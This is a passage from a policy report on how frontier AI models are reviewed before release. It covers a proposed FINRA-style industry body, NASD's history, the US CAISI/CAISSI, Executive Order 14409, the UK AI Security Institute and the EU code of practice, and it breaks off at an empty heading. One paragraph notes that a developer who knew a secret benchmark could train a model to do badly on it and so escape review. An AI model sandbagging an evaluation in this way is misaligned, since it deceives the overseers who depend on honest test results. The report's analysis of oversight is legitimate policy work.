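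One of Thomas's two main arguments for a private body is that a government agency could not hire the people it needs. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than a civil servant. At that rate, the $100 million from the levy would pay for 100 engineers and leave nothing for computers. Paying reviewers market rates would also make them less tempted by a later job at a developer, which would weaken one of the ties that threaten their independence.

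Thomas admits that Congress could give an agency the same advantages by exempting it from normal pay scales, funding it through industry fees and letting it make rules faster. But he says Congress has never done this for a direct regulator, though it has repeatedly done it for self-regulatory organizations (SROs). His argument therefore depends on what Congress has done in the past, and a single statute giving an agency these advantages could overcome it.

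Thomas also argues that an SRO would be harder for a president to control. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He concludes that no agency can now offer real independence from the president, so it has to come from the SRO's board. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This protection could matter if an administration wanted to rush the release of a friendly company's model or delay a critic's.

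But the president would still control the supervisor, which could veto new governors, change rules and hear appeals. Thomas would limit the supervisor's changes to subjects named in the statute and require it to give reasons that a court could review. These limits would do more to protect the rules than to protect a single release decision, because an official who wants to hurt a company may only need to delay its release by a few weeks.

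### FINRA's own board

Thomas relies on the independent majority to prevent capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the companies it reviews. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), shows what can happen without an independent majority. NASD supervised brokers and also ran the Nasdaq stock market. Some of its members were market makers, dealers who offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, earning the difference, called the spread.

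Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers quoted many shares almost entirely in even eighths. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would have lost at least $250, rather than as little as $125. Some dealers retaliated against competitors who offered better prices.

The SEC (1996) found that NASD had information pointing to this misconduct by 1990 but failed to investigate it properly, partly because market makers had undue influence over its regulatory work. NASD settled without admitting or denying these findings. The SEC censured NASD and imposed 14 requirements, but it imposed no fine because NASD had committed $100 million to better surveillance and enforcement.

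The order required NASD to give at least half its board seats to public and other non-industry members, and it gave the staff sole discretion over what to investigate and prosecute. For an AI industry body, staff discretion may matter as much as board membership, because a board can only judge the violations its staff are free to pursue.

NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006 and became part of FINRA the following year. The new board had 11 public governors and 10 from industry (SEC, 2008). It still has 10 industry seats, but FINRA gives the number of public seats as 11 on its website and 12 in a 2026 press release. FINRA's by-laws now require public governors to outnumber those from industry, which is stricter than the 1996 order.

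Public governors are not always independent of the industry. In 2017 the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), a group of lawyers who represent investors, criticised some public governors' ties to the financial industry. Its *FINRA Governance Review* proposed changes to the board and listed alternative candidates. PIABA's members bring cases against brokers, so they have their own interest in a stricter FINRA, but the trade publication InvestmentNews took the criticism seriously. Its 2017 editorial, *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors*, noted that others had questioned the board's membership before. On a board of 12 public and 10 industry governors, the industry has a majority if two public governors side with it.

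On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse the public majority on its board. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two on a board of 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive. Public governors would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats other than the chief executive's. The industry could also have a majority on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA is separately seeking relief from the part of the 1996 order that governs its board.

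FINRA argues that the change would make the board more efficient and let it use more industry expertise. It says the sale of Nasdaq removed some of the conflicts behind the 1996 order, and that its professional staff, independent hearings and the SEC would still protect the public. The point about Nasdaq is reasonable, since NASD no longer exists and FINRA does not run the market where its members made their money. But brokers still have an interest in lenient rules on how they treat customers.

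The nominations committee makes the request more serious than a shift of one or two seats suggests. FINRA's board appoints its public governors from candidates whom that committee nominates, so with a majority on both, the industry could choose the people who are meant to restrain it. An AI statute that left the board's composition to the SRO's by-laws could allow the same reversal once public attention had moved on.

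### Capture by the companies that pay

The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded reviewer to a credit-rating agency paid by bond issuers. It also warns of "composition drift", in which the changing interests of public governors gradually move a board away from public priorities. It recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for defining what counts as safe and adequately tested, though companies could still fund shared testing equipment. This arrangement would protect the standards better than Thomas's levy, but somebody would have to find the outside money, and Thomas considers congressional appropriations unstable.

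Thomas replies that every form of regulation is vulnerable to capture, including the current system, in which companies lobby in private. He also expects members to want enforcement because rules burden some developers more than others, so at least one company will usually gain when the SRO enforces a rule against its rivals.

This works less well when a rule affects everyone alike. If a test delays every developer's launch by a month, none gains customers from the others, but all lose a month's revenue from the new model. They might agree that the test should be easier. Nasdaq's market makers were also competitors, yet together they kept spreads wide while their regulator did little. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, which would make such an understanding easier to reach. Thomas points out that the small number would also make it easier for the public and the supervisor to watch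 them all.

Under compulsory membership, a statute could give the SRO a right to examine every model, so it could issue an adverse report without losing future work. This is a clear advantage over current arrangements, in which developers grant METR and other reviewers access one release at a time and can refuse it.

The same right would create a security problem, because the body would see unreleased models from every leading developer. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the body to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The body might also have to keep its findings secret, for example if they described a new way to break into important systems. The public would then learn little about why it had approved a model.

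### New and open-weight developers

An SRO can also protect its members from newcomers. In its 1996 order, the SEC found that NASD had judged some applicants by criteria that were not in its rules, taken too long to process their applications and restricted what they could do once admitted. The SEC did not say that NASD did this to protect existing members, but the applicants were potential competitors of those members.

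Thomas thinks the danger is smaller in frontier AI, where a model already costs billions of dollars in computing and compliance adds little. He would let the supervisor set the threshold and would include start-ups that develop new frontier models, so they could vote on the rules. This answers the objection for companies that can afford frontier models but does less for developers that publish their weights.

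Under his plan, people could deploy an open-weight model in the US only after it had passed the required tests and been added to a register. The supervisor would pay for the first test so that companies did not have to repeat it. Anyone deploying the model would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not trained it further in ways that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous. A small company could struggle to judge this, because further training for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards.

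Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote. Thomas gives security as one reason, since their staff could not get the clearances needed to test models for cyber or biological threats. He admits that determined individuals would still be able to use foreign models, and that the rules would mainly affect businesses. The register could keep a rejected model out of many American products, but its weights would remain on the internet.

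In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy wants the body to cover only developers of frontier models. Start-ups using another company's model and researchers working with open systems would be exempt. This would spare small companies from review, but the body would not cover a small company that removed the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model and offered it to the public.

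### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give a private body. Courts have let private organisations help regulate an industry if they remain subordinate to public officials. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

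Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so a court might treat it much like expelling a broker. The agency would then have to review the body's decision before it took effect. If the law required a certificate for every launch, the model would stay off the market during that review. If a developer could launch unless the body objected, the public might be using the model before the agency decided. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that Congress set deadlines for the agency and decide in advance whether a developer may deploy with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

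Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises a different objection for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group. He argues that anyone who exercises real executive power must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause prescribes, usually with the Senate's consent. FINRA's officials enforce federal law without being appointed this way, so he considers FINRA itself unconstitutional. This is an advocate's position rather than a court ruling, and the Foundation also argued it in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

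Thomas values the SRO's board because the president cannot dismiss its members. Morgan objects to this independence, believing that people who enforce federal law must answer to the president. Giving the board more power to act without the president would therefore serve Thomas's purpose better, but it would also make the board more vulnerable to Morgan's challenge.

Hoefer proposes a compromise in which the private body would test models, investigate failures and recommend action, but a federal agency would make binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. The scheme would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. This division of powers has a better chance of surviving in court, but the agency would need its own experts to judge the recommendations, just as a state would need experts to supervise IVOs.

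Cato doubts that a single AI version of FINRA would stay private in practice. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. In 1975, after repeated failures, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Cato expects the same to happen to an AI body that sets standards, investigates, judges and punishes. The approvals and appeals needed to control it would bring back the delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid.

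Its preferred design has several smaller evaluation bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One for cyber risks could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. Either only a public agency could impose a penalty or stop a release, or a private body's decision to do so would need prompt agency review.

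This would give decisions about biological weapons to people who understand biology. But a general-purpose model raises many risks at once, so its developer might need approval from several bodies, and the slowest would determine the launch date. Cato also acknowledges that developers might try to have their models assigned to the most lenient body. No existing agency is an obvious fit for handling loss of control, so CAISI would probably have to deal with it.

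### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to limit what they sell can break antitrust law, even if they say they are acting for safety. Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate standards among rival brokers because Congress wrote the SRO structure into law. He wants a similar exception for safety work by AI developers. The Standards Authority would have this protection only if Congress or the president provided it.

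Companies that form an industry body risk being sued. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The complaint does not concern the planned Standards Authority, but a written agreement among three of the same companies about when a model may be released would give plaintiffs more evidence of an agreement.

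The danger to competition depends on what the companies agree to do. If they adopt the same test for biological risk, they still compete, because a developer that passes early can launch early. An agreement that nobody will release a model for three months directly limits what customers can buy. NASD had to propose a rule that expressly banned market makers from coordinating their prices or punishing rivals for competing. An AI body could similarly forbid its members to discuss prices or planned launch dates, and have its own staff handle any release information it needed.

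Thomas suggests a temporary industry body that would not require a new statute. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The body could then write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could buy only from companies that followed them. But the developers would depend on the president for their legal protection, so the body would lack much of the political independence that Thomas wants a permanent one to have.

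## How do government agencies review models now, and how independent are they?

Government agencies are not funded by developers' fees, so they avoid one of the main threats to a private auditor's independence. But in the United States and Britain they normally need the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, and in the European Union the AI Office mostly receives documents. Agencies also depend on politicians, who set their budgets, choose their heads and may have their own reasons to want a model released or held back.

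| | National Security Agency (US) | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Decides which models the government should see early | Tests models and develops standards | Tests models and studies their risks | Supervises developers under the AI Act |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Documents, due at launch |
| Money | No new funds in the order | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
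| Findings | Secret | Unpublished since June 2026 | Partly public | Mostly confidential |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary review process.

A model that scores above a threshold on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

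The review process has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations that run critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

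The 30 days come before the model is released to partners, so officials may see it well before the public does. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer that allowed three days would still be within the limit.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order also sets no deadline for the government's answer in the first step. If a developer asks five weeks before it plans to give partners the model, and officials take three weeks to reply, only two weeks remain for testing unless the developer changes its plans. The firm adds that developers may learn little about how the NSA judged their model, because the government shares assessments only "as appropriate". That would make the result harder to challenge.

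The order expressly rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can stay out of the process, or take part and still release a model that worries the reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May amid an internal dispute.

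Participation may be less voluntary in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that companies that stay out could find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard for judging companies.

Developers also have a reason not to take part. Wilson Sonsini observes that the order's promise not to require licences does not cover export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5. A developer that asks whether its model is covered may therefore invite a restriction it could have avoided, though the government may learn of the model's abilities anyway.

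The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cautions that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear what resources the agencies will have for the new work.

The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as whether a model behaves as people intend, to AI security. If a developer said its model had been through the federal process, users would learn little about whether the model might deceive them.

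### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The White House briefed companies on it on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, according to people familiar with the plans. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, but the public could not read the framework.

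The order makes the benchmark classified, and the threshold is also secret. The framework is not classified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the "covered" label, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. These reasons apply much less to the rules on how long a review lasts, who takes part and what happens to the findings, because publishing those rules would not reveal any test questions.

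Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which is a serious gap because a review before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous open model from spreading.

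The secrecy also affects competition. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. A developer outside that group has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. It may also have to ask whether its model is covered, which could mean telling officials about an unreleased product.

The public also does not know who the trusted partners are or how the government chooses them. Early access could be valuable to a company. A bank with access to a new model a month before its competitors might find and fix flaws in its software while theirs were still exposed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, publish criteria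 for trusted partners. A rejected company could then at least check whether the government had followed its own criteria.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The government was testing models before the order. In November 2023 the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute at President Joe Biden's direction, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST and cannot require developers to do anything.

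CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so its staff can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Access to classified information is an important advantage over most private auditors, because judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work may require secret knowledge that a government cannot share with a consultancy.

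The agreements are voluntary, which weakens them. Third Way, a US think tank that wants mandatory vetting, objects in *Check Before Launch* that developers can walk away at any time. The terms are also hard for outsiders to check. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

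CAISI's findings also seem to have had little effect on the government's most drastic decision about a model. CAISI had apparently tested Fable 5 days before the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, and its director had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Even a competent agency with good access can have little influence if decision-makers are free to ignore it.

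### How much money does the centre have?

An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Third Way puts it at $15 million. Both figures are correct, but they cover different things.

Congress allotted CAISI "up to $10,000,000" for the 2026 fiscal year, in a statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The think tank IFP combines the two to get about $15 million for 2026. The loan period ended with that fiscal year on 30 September, so $10 million is the better figure for the centre's regular budget and $15 million for what it had available in 2026.

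Neither sum would pay for a large staff. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computers or contractors. The salary is about a fifth of what Thomas thinks a good AI engineer earns.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its work, including basic evaluations, and $84 million for everything in the administration's plan for AI. The plan's tasks include bringing experts into government, monitoring foreign models and developing standards, so not all of the $84 million would go to reviewing releases. The president requested $27 million in the 2027 budget, close to IFP's estimate for the limited version, but officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

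Both parties have shown some willingness to spend more on CAISI. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources and said the experts it needed could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

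IFP also supports a bill to set up a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for some of the centre's projects, such as fellowships and partnerships. IFP would keep public funding for the core work. But if developers paid for the fellowships of people who later tested their models, the centre would have a new conflict of interest that it now avoids through public funding.

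### The end of public reports

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June, asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). His letter came before the questions from Congress that the Associated Press dates to August.

Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe products. He pointed out that CAISI had found significant security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He also accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable and wanted the two agencies to work together.

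Some findings should stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help someone repeat the attack. But the centre could leave out the method and still publish which risks it tested, how long it had to test them, and whether it agreed with the developer. METR did something similar in its November assessment of Anthropic.

Secrecy also makes CAISI's own mistakes harder to find. If neither an approval nor the evidence for it is public, only other officials can catch a mistaken approval, and they may have wanted the same result. Secret reviews can still influence a developer, since NIST describes CAISI's agreements as a way to encourage voluntary improvements to products, but customers can't find out from them whether the developer made those improvements.

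### From CAISI to CAISSI

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

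In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

Who directs the centre's officials matters more than its name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal and that the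 centre remained part of the Commerce Department.

Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. A tester who reports to a presidential adviser may also hesitate to say that a model is dangerous if the president has just praised its developer. The removal of Burns and the end of public reports support this concern because they show that the administration is willing to intervene in the centre's work. However, there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result.

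The other reading is that the centre is gaining standing. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the government makes AI decisions. The events of June support this explanation, since the centre had tested a model that the government then restricted largely on other people's advice. The centre's leaders might be heard next time if they work beside the president's advisers. Some supporters also hope the centre will receive more money.

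Both readings can be true, because the closeness that gives officials influence over a decision also lets politicians influence those officials. The second reading would look stronger if CAISI publicly reported a serious danger in a model that the administration wanted to promote. While its reports remain unpublished, outsiders cannot see whether it makes such findings.

A law could partly separate influence from control. The House committee's bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, so a hostile administration could not easily abolish it. Congress could also require the centre to publish a summary of each review within a fixed time. Protecting the director from dismissal would be harder after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

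### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's counterpart to CAISSI, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has a much larger budget. The Associated Press describes the American centre's $10 million as about an eighth of the institute's annual budget, which would make the latter roughly $80 million. Transformer puts the American centre's budget at $15 million and the institute's at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million. The institute also has more than three times the staff. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the national budget.

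The institute tests models before and after release and publishes some of its results, including findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It has also been fairly open about its own failures, such as the hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. This suggests that the institute's larger budget buys better testing. However, CAISI may have reported flaws that developers could not mention because the work was classified, and developers choose what goes into a system card.

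The institute has no legal right to test a model, so its access depends on good relations with American companies. That access can end quickly, as when Anthropic refused in September to submit its latest model. The United States has also asked to test new models first. If developers agree and keep their launch dates, the British testers will have less time, and they may find a problem only after the developer has decided to release the model based on the American review.

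Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. These close links to the rest of government help explain why ministers and security agencies listen to the institute, but they also mean that it is not neutral. An adviser who helps a prime minister attract AI investment may find it awkward to lead the team that criticises an investor's model.

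### The EU code of practice

The European Union relies more on law than on agreements with individual companies. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, including by restricting a model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

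The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

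The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to write a safety framework, assess each model against it and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they put the model on the EU market.

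The code goes further than the California and New York laws on outside review. As well as testing a model itself, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test it for systemic risks. They need expertise in the risk, skill in testing models and adequate security. There are two exceptions:

- The new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable earlier one. Its benchmark scores must be no higher, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk.
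- The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception is sensible for a minor update, and it is unlikely to cover the models that most need review, because a much more capable model will normally score higher. The second is riskier. So few organisations can test frontier models that a developer might honestly fail to find one available. A developer could also make its search more likely to fail by offering a short contract on poor terms. The requirement to add uncertainty to the assessment gives some protection, but the developer decides how much to add.

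The code does not solve the selection problem either, because the developer still appoints its own evaluator. The code neither assigns evaluators nor provides a common fund to pay them. The developer does have to explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or show why an exception applied. If a developer used the exception for failed searches three times in a year, an official could ask why it kept failing to find an evaluator.

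The AI Office receives the developer's safety framework and a model report, which includes the risk assessment, the reasons for accepting the remaining risk and any available reports from external evaluators. Both documents should be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The public sees less, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

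The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, so the office may not see the complete argument for release until three weeks after people start using the model. It can still demand changes then, but the process is not a pre-release review like METR's work on Mythos 5.1 or CAISSI's testing.

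The office also has to cover many subjects with limited technical staff. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The Commission also sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help assess risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. Contractors bring scarce skills, but the same firms may want work from developers. The AI Act addresses such conflicts of interest more directly for its scientific panel, a group of experts that can alert the office to dangerous models and whose members must be independent of any AI developer.

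### Conflicts of interest inside government

A government can have a conflict of interest even when the official who reviews a model has no financial interest in its developer. Governments buy AI models, use them for defence and hope that their own country's developers will succeed. Any of these interests can make a particular finding unwelcome to the government.

The NSA decides which models need early review and is also a customer for those models. In April, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) cited an Axios report that the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations. In June, the executive order made the NSA's director the judge of which models count as covered. Three days later, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced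 models broadly available to their staff.

An agency with this conflict might overlook a model's faults because it wants the model quickly, or exaggerate the danger of a public release because it wants to keep a powerful hacking tool to itself. The NSA also has to choose between reporting software flaws so that companies can fix them and keeping them secret so that it can use them against foreign targets. It would face that choice more often with a model that finds hundreds of flaws. No public evidence shows that the NSA's use of Mythos Preview has affected its judgement of any model, but outsiders could hardly tell, because the benchmark, the threshold and the decisions are all secret.

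Burns's removal from CAISI shows that a government's dispute with a supplier can affect the agency that tests the supplier's models. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Transformer reports that observers attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. There was also a legitimate reason to hesitate over Burns, who had just left Anthropic and, as director, would have had to judge the company and its rivals. A rule that kept him out of decisions about Anthropic could have addressed that concern without removing him.

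Developers and their business partners can also bypass the testers and go to more senior officials. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it raised them with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee testing. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so its interests were mixed, though its concerns may have been sincere. A smaller company with the same information would probably have had to write to CAISI and wait for a reply.

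A government's interest in promoting national companies also puts pressure on its reviewers, though less obviously. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's mission of creating the conditions for economic growth could conflict with CAISI's concern for safety. Both of the CAISI evaluations that Budd's letter cites were of DeepSeek, and Budd valued them partly for helping American leadership. Even if such findings are accurate, a reviewer that publishes the faults of foreign models but not those of domestic ones gives buyers a misleading comparison.

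European governments have similar interests. In February 2025 Britain signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, on the same day it announced the AI Security Institute's present name. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the AI Act leave the most capable general-purpose models to codes of conduct, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American developers. The final act was stricter, which suggests that one country's favourite company may find it somewhat harder to shape rules agreed among 27 countries.

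Moving a testing agency to another department often replaces one conflict with another. Some members of Congress have discussed putting CAISI under the Department of Energy, the Department of War or the State Department. The Department of Energy has expertise in nuclear security, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War would be a major customer for the models it tested.

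The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the evaluation standards and checks them, with no outside expert able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.

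The laboratories depend on the Defense Department, which sponsors them and would choose which ones took part. A laboratory might therefore find it easier to tell Anthropic or OpenAI that a model was dangerous than to tell the Pentagon that it should not have such a model. Sending reports to Congress as well as to the NSA would give someone outside the executive branch a chance to notice if a laboratory held back from warning the Pentagon.

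## What power can a review have over a release?

Even a reviewer with no conflict of interest may change nothing if the developer is free to ignore the findings. A review can serve as private advice, a published opinion, a certificate that brings some benefit, or a veto. All four give the developer some reason to respond, but only a veto makes it unlawful to release the model against the reviewer's decision.

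### What makes a developer respond

A developer may follow private advice because the advice is good. It also has a legal motive, since a court could later treat a warning in the developer's files as evidence that it knew of a danger and did nothing. But the developer can still decide that the reviewer is mistaken or that the risk is worth taking, and outsiders will not learn that anyone objected.

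Even when access is compulsory, the review may be only advisory. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that a developer could then release the model without the government's approval, without fixing any problems the NSA found, and before the NSA had finished testing.

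A published opinion also reaches customers, investors and legislators, who may put pressure on the developer. So far, METR's published reviews have not visibly changed a release, partly because METR agreed each time that the overall risk was low. A developer facing a worse verdict could still go ahead if its customers cared more about the model's usefulness than about a risk to strangers. It could also publish a reply, and most readers would struggle to tell which technical argument was right.

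How much a certificate can influence a release depends on what the developer gets for it. Suppose a developer needs one to sell a model to the government, those sales are worth $300 million, and the review would delay the launch by a month. The developer will wait if the delay costs $200 million, but will launch without the certificate and give up the sales if it costs $500 million.

A company can treat a small fine as a cost of selling its model. The Secure AI Act would fine a developer at least $100,000 for each day it sold a model without giving the NSA access, after notice and seven days to comply. At the minimum rate, that is $36.5 million a year, or about 1.2% of the revenue from a model that earns $3 billion. The bill as described here sets no maximum, so the deterrent would depend on how much more than the minimum the government sought.

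A developer cannot legally ignore a veto, but it can still try to persuade the reviewer, go to court, launch in another country or keep the model for its own use. Much also depends on whether a release can go ahead before the reviewer decides. New medicines stay off the market until the regulator approves them. If an agency can only block a release, the launch goes ahead unless the agency acts in time. An agency with too few staff would therefore delay safe models if its approval were required, and let dangerous ones through if it only had the power to block.

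### How the government stopped Claude Fable 5

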